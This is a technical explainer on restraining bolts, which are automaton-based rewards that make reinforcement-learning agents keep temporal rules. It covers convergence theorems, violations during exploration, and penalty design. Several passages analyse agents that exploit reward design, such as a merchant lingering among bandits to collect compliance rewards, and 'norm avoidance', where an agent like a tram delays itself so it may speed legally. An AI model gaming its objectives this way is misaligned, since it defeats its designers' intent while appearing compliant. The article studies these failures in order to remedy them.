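# Constraint violations during learning when rules are enforced by automaton-based rewards

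## How an automaton's rewards are meant to make a learning agent keep a rule

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and gradually comes to favour the actions that have brought the most reward. It learns only from these numbers, so anyone who wants it to follow a rule while doing its task must express the rule as numbers too. A restraining bolt does this by running alongside the agent, using a small automaton to track whether the agent is keeping the rule, and adding its own rewards or penalties to those of the task.

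*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the scheme and named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. One of its examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot can find the trays and tables, and it earns a reward for each delivery, but it cannot tell a child from an adult. The bolt has separate detectors for identity, age and what each guest has received, so it can reward the robot for giving everybody one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. Nobody has to rebuild the robot's perception or write down how its movements relate to the guests' ages, because the two are already linked in the world where the robot practises. However, a bolt influences the agent only through what the agent learns, so it has little effect early in training, when the agent has learned very little.

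### Learning from rewards

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each move. For example, a robot might carry samples through a building. Its state is its position, and its actions are steps in four directions. The probabilities account for occasional wheel slips. The robot earns 10 points when it brings a sample into the laboratory, which ends the run.

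A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. Its value in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, 10 points received six steps from now count as 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3.

At the start the agent has the list of states and actions but neither the chances nor the rewards, and it has to sample both by acting. Q-learning does this with a table. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each time the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects one entry. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the correction in two lines, which combine into one:

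Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value as estimated from the latest step and its previous value in the table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old value in each update. If a task has too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the values instead.

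The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest current estimate. An agent that followed it from the first step could settle on a mediocre policy and never discover a better one. During training, the agent therefore explores by picking a random action on a fraction ε of its steps, called the exploration rate. De Giacomo and colleagues set ε to 0.2 in their experiments, or one random step in five.

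### The laboratory rule as a formula and an automaton

Suppose the robot must not enter the laboratory before disinfecting. No reward in the MDP above can express this rule, because the rule depends on the order of events and the state is only the robot's position. At the laboratory door, that position is the same whether or not the robot has been to the disinfection station.

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a language for such rules. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give its exact semantics. A trace is a finite sequence of instants, and at each instant certain propositions (yes-or-no facts about the world) are true. The laboratory rule needs two propositions: *lab*, "the robot is in the laboratory", and *dis*, "the robot is disinfecting". Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has operators that refer to time:

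- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at instant i if ψ holds at some instant j, with j no earlier than i and no later than the end of the trace, and φ holds at every instant from i up to but not including j.
- ◇φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates *true* U φ.
- □φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬◇¬φ, so φ holds from now to the end of the trace.

In this notation the rule reads:

(¬lab U dis) ∨ □¬lab

Either the robot stays out of the laboratory until it disinfects, or it stays out for the whole run. The second half is necessary because "until" requires the disinfecting to happen, so without it a robot that stayed in the corridor all day and never disinfected would break the rule. Rules of this form are common enough to have a standard name, "precedence". *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of reusable templates, lists them in the form "S precedes P".

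Since ¬lab has to hold only at the instants before *dis*, a robot that enters the laboratory and disinfects at the same instant keeps the rule. This can't happen if the disinfection station is in the corridor, but if it is a spray just inside the laboratory door, the designer has to decide whether the rule was meant to allow it.

For every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. The automaton for the laboratory rule has three memory states. It starts in "not yet disinfected", and at each instant it reads which propositions are true and moves as follows:

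| Memory state | Neither true | *dis* only | *lab* only | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet disinfected | Not yet disinfected | Disinfected | Rule broken | Disinfected |
| Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The automaton accepts a run that ends in either of the top two states. No reading leads out of "rule broken", because disinfecting afterwards does not undo the entry. A state with no way out is called a sink. "Disinfected" is also a sink, but an accepting one.

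Run-time monitoring has terms for these differences. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) uses four verdicts, which can be assigned to an automaton's states. In the state "not yet disinfected", the rule is currently satisfied, but the robot may still break it. In "disinfected" the rule is permanently satisfied, and in "rule broken" it is permanently violated. The fourth verdict, currently violated, does not occur here. It would apply to a rule such as "disinfect at some point before the run ends" until the robot disinfects.

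A three-state automaton is small, but De Giacomo and colleagues note that in the worst case the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, reply in effect that this seldom matters, because most norms of practical interest have few temporal operators and little nesting.

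### What the bolt does at each step

In De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, a short version of the original work, the traffic between agent and bolt is simple. One step of training goes like this:

1. The agent takes an action, and the world changes.
2. The agent's sensors read its new state, here its position. Separately, the bolt's detectors read which propositions are now true. These detectors make up the labelling function.
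3. The automaton takes that reading and moves to its next memory state.
4. The bolt sends the agent a code for the new memory state, together with any reward or penalty, which the agent adds to the reward from its task.
5. The agent corrects its estimate for the action it has just taken, and chooses again.

The agent never receives the propositions themselves. For a bolt with one rule, it needs only one extra state variable, which can be an integer: 0 for "not yet disinfected", 1 for "disinfected", 2 for "rule broken". Every step after the detectors relies on their readings being correct, and Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler assume a correct labelling function.

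Adding the automaton's memory state to the robot's position solves the problem of the laboratory door. The agent now learns on a product process, an MDP whose states are pairs of the two. Standing at the door undisinfected and standing there disinfected are now different states with separate entries in the table, so the agent can learn to turn back in the first and enter in the second. With three memory states, a building with 20 positions gives 60 pairs. Each further rule multiplies that number, though the robot may be unable to reach many of the combinations.

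With several rules, each with its own automaton and its own amount rᵢ, the reward for a step in the original scheme is

R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over every rule i whose automaton is in an accepting state after the step

where R is the task's own reward. The equivalence between this product process and the original problem underlies the scheme's optimality theorem, which concerns policies that earn the highest total reward.

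The bolt supplies its number in step 4, after the robot has already acted in step 1, and it never inspects or stops an intended action. The code 0 identifies the situation but gives no warning, and until the robot has tried the door in that situation, its table holds no evidence of what follows. De Giacomo and colleagues say that the learning agent "cannot anticipate the effect of an action before the action is executed". A shield, by contrast, operates between the agent's choice and its execution and blocks actions it classifies as unsafe.

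Some invented numbers show how the correction works. Suppose the bolt gives a penalty of 20 points for entering undisinfected, and the run ends there. The robot is at the door and not yet disinfected. Its table lists a value of 10 for "enter", which would be correct without the bolt, and 5.3 for "set off for the disinfection station", which is correct for a detour of six extra steps. The greedy policy therefore enters. The step yields 10 − 20 = −10, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for "enter" drops only to 8, which is still more than 5.3. A second entry lowers it to 6.2 and a third to about 4.6, after which the greedy policy goes to disinfect. A penalty of 100 would have made the policy switch after one entry, but it could not have prevented that entry because the penalty was not yet reflected in the table.

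### Paying for compliance or fining the breach

The original restraining bolt attaches rewards to formulas that describe good behaviour. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found that this causes problems with conditional rules. An agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not cut it" at every step it spends away from trees. If the bolt gives a reward at each such step, the agent can collect more reward by making the run longer. In their experiments, the agent did this and got stuck in cycles.

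In one small example, a merchant crosses a map to a market, collecting resources on the way, under a rule against taking wood. With γ = 0.9, the reward for compliance must exceed 103.1 points per step to make leaving the wood alone the better plan, but it must stay below 60.0 to keep the merchant from doing better by lingering in a bandit area, so no value meets both conditions. In the bandit area, the merchant collects the reward for not cutting trees while it tries and fails to escape. After 15 attempts its damage reaches the maximum, which costs it 50 points. The laboratory rule has the same weakness, since "not yet disinfected" is an accepting state and a robot that loiters in the corridor would collect the reward there.

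The objection applies to rewards given at every step. De Giacomo and colleagues had already provided a proposition, *Done*, which becomes true when an episode ends. With a formula that uses *Done*, the agent can receive its reward once, at the end, so loitering earns nothing extra. However, delayed rewards are harder to learn from.

The 2024 remedy reversed the scheme. The designer writes a formula for the violation and attaches a penalty to it. For the laboratory, the formula is ¬dis U (lab ∧ ¬dis), which means that the robot is in the laboratory and has not disinfected up to and including that instant. The automaton keeps its three states and its transition table, but its accepting state now means "rule broken". An agent that never triggers the rule now receives neither a reward nor a penalty from the bolt.

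If the automaton can never leave the "rule broken" state, then after the first violation the penalties no longer depend on whether the robot keeps the rule. A restraining bolt that penalizes every step spent in that state continues to do so after the robot has left the laboratory and washed. If it penalizes only the arrival in that state, further undisinfected entries in the same run bring no penalty. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after a violation. For a simple prohibition, it returns to its initial state and can register the next breach. They report that without the reset, a merchant who has to cross one dangerous area would not have avoided a second one. The reset also affects violation counts. Without it, a run contains at most one breach of the laboratory rule, while with it, a robot that stays inside undisinfected for 20 steps may commit 20.

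The penalty for breaking a rule must be large enough that the policy with the highest total reward keeps the rule. In the laboratory example, entering at once is worth 10 minus the penalty and the detour is worth 5.3, so the penalty must exceed 4.7. The 2019 paper requires the bolt's rewards to be of the same order of magnitude as the task's, but does not cover how to choose the scaling factor. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan first set their penalties by trial and error, and later devised an algorithm that computes the smallest sufficient ones. For one pair of norms, staying out of dangerous areas and surrendering one's goods if attacked there, the penalties set by trial and error were 5 and 120, and the computed ones were 2.9 and 67.7. The earlier penalties were thus some 70 to 80 per cent higher than necessary, which is safer than setting them too low. However, the algorithm takes a lot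 of computation, and Neufeld and colleagues judged it infeasible for the game of Pac-Man.

Other current work keeps the automaton but changes how the penalty enters learning. In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use automata to detect violations and convert them into costs. They then add these costs to the policy's training through a Lagrangian scheme, a standard way of trading a cost off against a reward. These costs, too, are based on what the agent has already done.

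### Three questions about keeping the rule

Asking whether a bolt "works" can mean at least three different questions, so it is easy to get an answer to the wrong one. A bolt can do well on one question and badly on another.

An agent can break the rule while it is learning. Some violations come from wrong estimates, like the three entries above. Others come from exploration, and better estimates do not prevent those. With ε = 0.2 and four actions, a robot standing undisinfected at the laboratory door will step inside by chance one time in twenty, however accurate its estimates are.

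The robot can still break the rule in the limit, the idealised end of training where its estimates have converged to the true optimal values and it acts greedily on them. With a fine of 4, it keeps entering undisinfected forever, because doing so is optimal under the rewards it receives. Chance can also make it impossible to always keep the rule. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to avoid collisions above all else. Every trip carries some risk, so the car stays in the garage if the rule has strict enough priority, and otherwise it will sometimes hit something.

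Every deployed agent uses a policy obtained after finite training, and such a policy may still break the rule. Its estimates are partly wrong, and a small shortfall in total reward need not mean few violations. If the fine is 5, for example, disinfecting first is worth 5.3 from the door and entering without disinfecting is worth 5. A policy can therefore break the rule on every run and still come within about 0.3 points of the best possible total.

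De Giacomo and colleagues state in their conclusions that "we do not guarantee the satisfaction of the restraining bolt constraints during training". They contrast their work in this respect with constrained policy optimization, which builds the constraint into each update of the policy. They also do not guarantee "hard satisfaction" after training, and they contrast this with shielding and related methods. They explain that "You can't teach pigs to fly", meaning that a bolt may demand anything its author can write as a formula, including things no policy can achieve.

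That reason covers impossible rules but does not mention penalties that are too small or training that stops too early, though the disclaimer is broad enough to include both. An earlier passage of the same paper makes a stronger claim, that with enough training the computed policy will in general satisfy the bolt's specifications once it runs in the real world. The two statements are consistent only if the earlier one is an expectation and the disclaimer marks the limit of what the paper proved.

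The lack of protection during training also matters less in their set-up because they assume that the agent learns in a simulator before it acts in the real world. A robot that enters the laboratory during training therefore contaminates nothing. When an agent learns in the real world, its violations during training can do real harm.

For anyone who needs certainty about the finished policy, the paper suggests model checking, which exhaustively verifies a system against a formula. That would first require a model of how the agent's actions affect the facts the bolt monitors, and one of the bolt's main attractions was that designers didn't have to build such a model.

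## What the convergence theorems promise and what they require

The main formal result about restraining bolts, Theorem 6 of De Giacomo and colleagues, is that an agent with a bolt can find its best policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the product process. Any policy that is optimal there is also optimal for the restrained problem. "Optimal" here means only that the policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

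The theorem reduces a learning problem in which rewards depend on history to a standard one, but it does not show that a learner will solve the standard problem. Showing that requires the convergence theorems for Q-learning and related algorithms, which predate restraining bolts and have their own conditions.

### From optimal reward to compliance

The proof of Theorem 6 starts with an ordinary MDP whose states are triples of the agent's state s, the automata's memory states q, and the current reading ℓ of all the propositions. The agent never receives ℓ, so the proof has to remove it, which is valid only if ℓ does not help predict the next step once q and s are known. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that ℓ is unnecessary because the next memory state follows from the present one and the new reading. That is true of the automaton, but the new reading may itself depend on ℓ.

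A robot might be given the rule "do not enter the laboratory while the warning light is on" when it cannot see the light, which stays on for hours. The automaton needs only two memory states, "kept" and "broken", neither of which records whether the light is on. A robot at the door that has kept the rule so far is therefore in the same product state whether the light is on or off, even though entering violates the rule only when the light is on. To rule out such cases, the theorem requires that the agent's state and the memory states together contain everything that affects what happens next. The disinfection rule meets this condition because the robot's position determines both propositions and the automaton stores the one past event that matters. For the warning light, the designer would have to let the agent observe the light or add an automaton that tracks it.

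Even where the theorem applies, it yields compliance only if compliance is optimal. If the penalty for entering undisinfected is below the threshold of 4.7, the theorem still holds, but the policy the robot can then learn breaks the rule. The threshold depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, which De Giacomo and colleagues used in their experiments, a six-step detour reduces a reward of 10 by only 0.06, so a penalty of 0.1 would be enough to make compliance optimal.

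### When the estimates converge

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table of estimates converges to the true optimal values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and two further conditions hold. One is that, for each pair of a state and an action, the learning rates α used on successive tries add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets this condition. Because the sum is infinite, the estimate can move as far as it needs to from a bad starting value, and because the squares have a finite sum, the effects of chance eventually average out. A constant α of 0.1, as in the earlier example of the robot at the door, does not meet the condition, and in a task with random outcomes the estimates would keep fluctuating with the latest results.

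The other condition, which Watkins and Dayan call the most important, is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. They concede that this may seem strong, but add that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under weaker conditions when outcomes are random. This is because any finite number of tries can produce unrepresentative outcomes.

Their theorem also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, so it does not cover an agent that estimates values with a neural network. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. The theorem does extend to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end in a goal state, as many episodic tasks are.

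None of this requires the agent to behave well while it learns. Q-learning corrects its estimates using the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent then takes it. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) points out that the agent could choose its actions uniformly at random forever and its table would still converge. A robot trained this way would enter the laboratory undisinfected as often in its millionth episode as in its first, although the greedy policy read from its table afterwards would have improved.

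Sarsa, the algorithm family used in the original restraining bolt experiments, ties learning more closely to behaviour. Its single-step version replaces the maximum in the Q-learning rule with the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The estimates therefore account for the reward the agent loses through its own random actions. They reach the optimal values only if exploration fades. Singh and colleagues call a way of acting GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration") if the agent takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and the probability that it takes a non-greedy action goes to zero. They show that an exploration rate of ε = c/n(s) meets both conditions, where n(s) is the number of visits to the state so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With such a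 schedule, a table of estimates, and learning rates like those above, both the estimates and the agent's behaviour converge to the optimum. The same schedule also makes Q-learning's behaviour converge to the optimum.

Singh and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. Under the laboratory rule, this assumption fails within a single run, because no reading leads out of "disinfected" or "rule broken". Restarting supplies the missing connection by returning the robot to the start, undisinfected, at each new episode.

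If ε stays constant, Sarsa converges instead to the best policy for an agent that always explores at that rate. This policy can be more cautious. Suppose the short route to the disinfection station passes the laboratory door for one step, and another route avoids the door but is one step longer. The short route is worth 5.3 if nothing goes wrong. With ε = 0.2 and four actions, the robot has a 5 per cent chance of stepping inside by accident, and with a penalty of 20 that outcome is worth −10. Ignoring the robot's other random steps, the short route is then worth about 0.95 × 5.3 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.5, and the longer one 0.9 × 5.3 = 4.8. Sarsa would learn to take the longer route, while Q-learning would still rate the short one higher, so the robot would keep having accidents there during training.

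The cautious policy that Sarsa learns makes violations rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because an agent with a constant ε still takes random steps in every state it visits. Singh and colleagues call learning with constant exploration somewhat self-contradictory. The learning rate has to shrink to zero for the estimates to converge, so in the limit the agent keeps exploring but can no longer learn from it.

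These proofs do not cover the original experiments, in which De Giacomo and colleagues trained with 100-step Sarsa. Singh and colleagues remark that their results do not seem to extend naturally to multi-step algorithms.

### Breaking the rule is part of the condition

One pair in the table is the action "enter the laboratory", taken at the door in the memory state "not yet disinfected". The convergence theorem guarantees good behaviour in the limit only if the robot tries this pair infinitely often, and every try is a violation. A rule that allowed the run to continue after a violation would require even more violations. With 20 positions and four actions, the table would contain up to 80 entries for the memory state "rule broken", and the robot could practise those only by breaking the rule first.

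Violations can be rare even if there are infinitely many of them. Their frequency depends on the exploration rate, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. Suppose the greedy policy is already perfect in the first episode, so that every violation comes from exploration. When the robot explores, it picks each of the four actions with equal probability, and one of them leads through the door. Suppose also that its wheels never slip, that its random steps do not change how long it spends beside the door, and that an undisinfected entry ends the episode.

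With ε = 0.2, the robot again has a 0.05 chance of entering accidentally at each step beside the door. If it spends three steps there before it has disinfected, it avoids a violation with probability 0.95³ = 0.857. It therefore breaks the rule in about 14 per cent of episodes, even though its greedy policy never breaks it.

Suppose instead that it spends one such step per episode and that ε = 1/n in episode n, so that it acts randomly in the first episode and less and less often afterwards. The chance of a violation in episode n is then 1/(4n), and the expected number of violations over 10,000 episodes is about 2.4. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, the expected number grows without limit as training continues, rising by about 0.6 with each tenfold increase in episodes.

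| Exploration rate in episode n | Steps beside the door | Expected violations in 100 episodes | In 10,000 | In 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 14 | 1,426 | 142,625 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1/n | 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 1/n² | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The schedule in the last row keeps the expected total from exceeding about 0.41 however long training lasts, but it fails the convergence condition, which requires infinitely many entries. If the expected number of entries over all of training is finite, then with probability 1 the robot enters only a finite number of times. This holds for any schedule, so no way of exploring can satisfy the theorem and also keep the expected number of violations finite.

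Assuming a perfect greedy policy makes the fading schedules in particular look better than they are. With ε = 1/n, the robot takes only about ten random steps beside the door in 10,000 episodes. If its table were wrong at the start, it would have little new experience to correct it with, and the theorems give no bound on how long the correction could take. Separate results on rates of convergence address how quickly estimates improve.

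### When the best policy is the wrong one

Even an agent that has met every condition and reached the optimum may do something its designer did not want. The merchant of Neufeld and colleagues, for which no payment for compliance was suitable, shows how this happens. It starts in the bandit area and earns 50 points for extracting a resource, 100 for each one it unloads at the market, and r for every step on which it has not broken the rule against taking wood. Neufeld and colleagues compare three plans and give the value of each:

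- Obey the rule, and take only ore to the market: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
- Break the rule, and take both ore and wood: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴
- Stay among the bandits for 15 steps, then pay 50 points for the damage: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Cutting the tree forfeits one payment of r, but it brings in 50 points at once and another 100 six steps later. Obeying is therefore better than cutting only if r exceeds 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.1 for γ = 0.9. Staying with the bandits gives up the whole task in return for five extra payments, and obeying is better than that only if r is below 60.0. The values for a few sizes of r, rounded to whole points, show what happens in between and on either side:

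| Payment r per step | Obey and trade | Cut the tree and trade | Stay with the bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | **436** | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | **625** |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | **863** |

The merchant earns most by cutting the tree when r is below about 73.6, and by never leaving the bandits when r is above that. No value of r makes the designer's intended plan the best one. A merchant that stays among the bandits never cuts a tree, so a high r does secure compliance, but the task is not completed. Theorem 6 holds in every case, since the agent can learn whichever policy earns most.

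A different discount factor would solve this particular problem. With γ = 0.8, the two limits become 76.2 and 123.3, and any amount between them makes obeying the best of the three plans. But Neufeld and colleagues object that the designer may have already tuned γ to the agent's main task and may not be free to change it.

If the bolt instead takes p points from the merchant for cutting the tree, obeying is worth 75.4, cutting is worth 143.0 − 0.656p, and staying with the bandits is worth −10.3. The penalty must still exceed 103.1, but it no longer has an upper limit, so a designer who is unsure can choose a larger number. The designer still needs a way to find the lower limit in a task too large to work out by hand.

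### Penalties calculated from a ranking of norms

Neufeld and colleagues' 2025 algorithm for this belongs to a scheme called the ordered normative restraining bolt, in which the designer ranks the norms by importance. Each norm has its own reward function, which is −1 at every violation and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value under that function is the negative of its expected discounted number of violations.

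A policy is "maximally compliant" if it is optimal for every norm at once, from every state. Neufeld and colleagues' first theorem, which follows almost directly from this definition, states that such a policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm. A maximally compliant policy exists if in every state at least one action is optimal for all the norms together. Conflicts between norms can prevent this, in which case the designer uses the norms' ranking to select policies, keeping those that are best for the top norm, then those among them that are best for the second, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues prove that at least one policy always remains after this selection. They also prove that, with the calculated penalties, every policy that earns the highest total reward is among the remaining policies.

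Theorem 6 lacks this link from optimality to compliance. Consider a merchant whose most important norm is to reach the market before sunset and whose second is to avoid dangerous areas. It cannot keep both, because every route to the market passes through danger. With calculated penalties of 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering danger, it crosses one dangerous area and avoids the next. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, and a designer guessing the numbers might well have made it the larger one. If the only norm is to avoid danger, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out, which is also an optimal policy and involves no violations.

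Discounting gives later violations less weight. With γ = 0.9, a violation 22 steps from now counts for about a tenth of one committed immediately. Even breaking the rule at every step from then on would add only 0.98 to the discounted count, less than the 1 added by a single violation now. A policy that minimises the discounted count may therefore put violations off rather than avoid them. When violations are equally bad whenever they occur, the minimum can be misleading unless γ is close to 1 or runs are short.

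Calculating the penalties for the pair of norms about sunset and danger took about two and a half hours on one processor core, for a small grid map. The calculation uses a form of value iteration, which computes values from the transition probabilities rather than from trial and error. The designer therefore needs a model of the task, and the algorithm in effect identifies the compliant policy before the agent acts.

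All four theorems are about optimal policies, and none limits the number of violations before the agent reaches an optimal policy. Neufeld and colleagues fix the penalties and then train their agent by Q-learning. The size of the penalties does not affect the random steps, so the figures of 1,430 and 2.4 would be the same under an ordered bolt.

### Keeping the rule by making it not apply

An agent can also reduce its violations to zero by creating conditions in which the norm no longer applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. For example, a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent benefits from seeking out orange ghosts. Similarly, a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late can wait at a stop to pick up more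 passengers, fall behind schedule, and then speed without breaking the rule as written.

Alcaraz constructed six small deterministic cases and compared the policy with the highest task reward against a judgement of what the agent ought to do. The two agreed in only one case, where a car drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road. This low agreement overstates the problem of avoidance, because in three of the other cases the policy simply broke the norm, which an adequate penalty could have prevented. The remaining two are better examples of avoidance. In one, a tram delays itself in order to speed, and in the other, a car with a blocked road drives on the pavement although a legal detour exists. A bolt whose formula includes the exception would record no violation in either case, so even a policy that kept violations to the minimum could do both.

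The remedies Alcaraz tested keep separate estimates for violations and for departures from a norm that the agent itself made inapplicable, and give both priority over reward. Depending on the version, they produced the intended behaviour in four, five or all six cases. Unlike a restraining bolt, they need a training signal that shows when an exception has come into force. The versions that got five and six cases right also need information about which states count as goals.

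### Agents that must succeed in every environment

The need to try everything also arises beyond tables and finite MDPs. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that must cope with any environment with computable probabilities, including ones that change over time or never return to an earlier state. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible there.

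Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event, such as the destruction of the agent, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when there is no longer an endlessly recurring, recognisable kind of situation in which some fixed course of action would cause it with at least a certain probability. In their view, an agent that can no longer destroy itself in this sense has usually lost so much of its power to act that they call it incapacitated.

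For the proof, suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although the opportunity keeps coming back. There is another environment that matches all its experience so far but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must succeed in every environment therefore has to keep trying forever. If each try carries at least some fixed chance of destruction, the chance of surviving all of them is zero. The argument assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum, since an agent already receiving near-maximal reward would have no reason to look further. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that approach optimality only on average over time.

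The theorem does not apply directly to a robot with a restraining bolt. It concerns agents that are guaranteed to succeed in all computable environments, and Cohen and colleagues explain that ε-greedy exploration gives no such guarantee, because it can miss features that appear only at ever longer intervals. The theorem also does not assume that the environment restarts, whereas a robot with a bolt usually trains in episodes. For a finite task with restarts, the theorem is hardly needed, because the convergence condition already implies that the robot will enter the laboratory undisinfected, and each restart gives it another opportunity to do so.

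Restarting an agent undoes the harm it has caused only if the restart also resets the world. Cohen and colleagues criticise the common assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other, because it implies that every mistake can be undone. A simulator makes the assumption true by resetting the robot and the laboratory together. A robot that trains in a real building may return to its starting point each morning, but the contamination from the day before remains. This restart resets only the state in the agent's table, yet the mathematics of convergence is the same for both kinds of restart.

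Cohen and colleagues respond by aiming for a weaker guarantee than optimality. They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so less and less often as it learns. They prove that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. A mentor who always disinfects first would never make the forbidden entry while exploring for the robot. When Mentee is not deferring, however, it chooses whatever looks best given its current beliefs, so it could still enter undisinfected if it wrongly predicted that doing so would bring more reward.

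## How far from the promised behaviour an agent is after finite training

The convergence theorems apply to training that never ends. In practice training is finite, and the resulting policy earns somewhat less expected total reward than the best one. This shortfall is the optimality gap, η. Because η is measured in reward points, it doesn't directly give the number of times the agent violates the laboratory rule, which is what anyone who cares about the rule wants to know.

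### Converting a gap in reward into violations

Suppose the bolt takes r points for every violation, and the best policy never commits one. Let J be the discounted task reward that a policy can expect, and V its expected number of violations, discounted in the same way. The policy's total is then J − rV, and the best policy's total is simply its task reward, J*. If the policy's gap is at most η, then

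J − rV ≥ J* − η, and therefore V ≤ (η + J − J*) / r

The difference J − J* is the extra task reward that the policy gains by breaking the rule. If no policy can gain more than Δ in this way, then

V ≤ (η + Δ) / r

In the laboratory example with γ = 0.9 and every run starting at the door, going straight in earns 10 and disinfecting first earns 5.3, so Δ is 4.7. With a penalty of 20 and a gap of 0.3, the robot commits at most (0.3 + 4.7)/20 = 0.25 violations per run.

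This bound is often too pessimistic. Even with η = 0 it allows 0.235 violations per run, although the optimal policy commits none. The reason is that it credits the policy with the full gain of 4.7, however rarely the policy breaks the rule. A tighter version uses r₀, the smallest penalty that makes compliance optimal, which is also 4.7 here. At that penalty no policy beats the compliant one, so J − r₀V ≤ J*, and the gain J − J* is at most r₀V. Substituting this above gives, for any penalty larger than r₀,

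V ≤ η / (r − r₀)

| Penalty r | Gap η | (η + Δ)/r | η/(r − r₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The top row matches the policy described earlier that breaks the rule on every run. With a penalty of 100, a policy with the same gap can break the rule in at most about 1 in 300 runs.

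A small average gap can hide a serious fault. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 start at the disinfection station and the remaining one starts at the door. The learned policy is flawless from the station, but from the door it always walks straight in, which breaks the rule. With a penalty of 20, it loses 15.3 points on one run in 100, so the average gap is 0.15. The tighter bound gives 0.01 violations per run, which is exactly right. In 10,000 runs, the robot will break the rule about 100 times. An engineer comparing average rewards might easily attribute a difference of 0.15 points to chance.

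Because V is a discounted count, it also understates the actual number of violations. In a run of at most H steps, each violation has a weight of at least γ^H, so the expected undiscounted number is at most V/γ^H. Dividing by γ^H multiplies the bound by 2.7 for γ = 0.999 and runs of 1,000 steps, but by about 38,000 for γ = 0.9 and runs of only 100 steps, which makes the bound useless. A discount factor close to 1 avoids this problem but makes the optimality gap much harder to close.

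### How much experience Q-learning needs

Sample complexity is the amount of experience an algorithm needs to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen confidence. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how it grows for Q-learning. To bring every entry of the table within ε of its true value, with high probability, Q-learning needs on the order of

|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

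samples, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. (In this formula and the ones below, ε is a target accuracy and not the exploration rate.) The expression leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state-action pair in each round. For an agent that learns from a single continuous run, Li and colleagues found the same fourth power of 1/(1 − γ).

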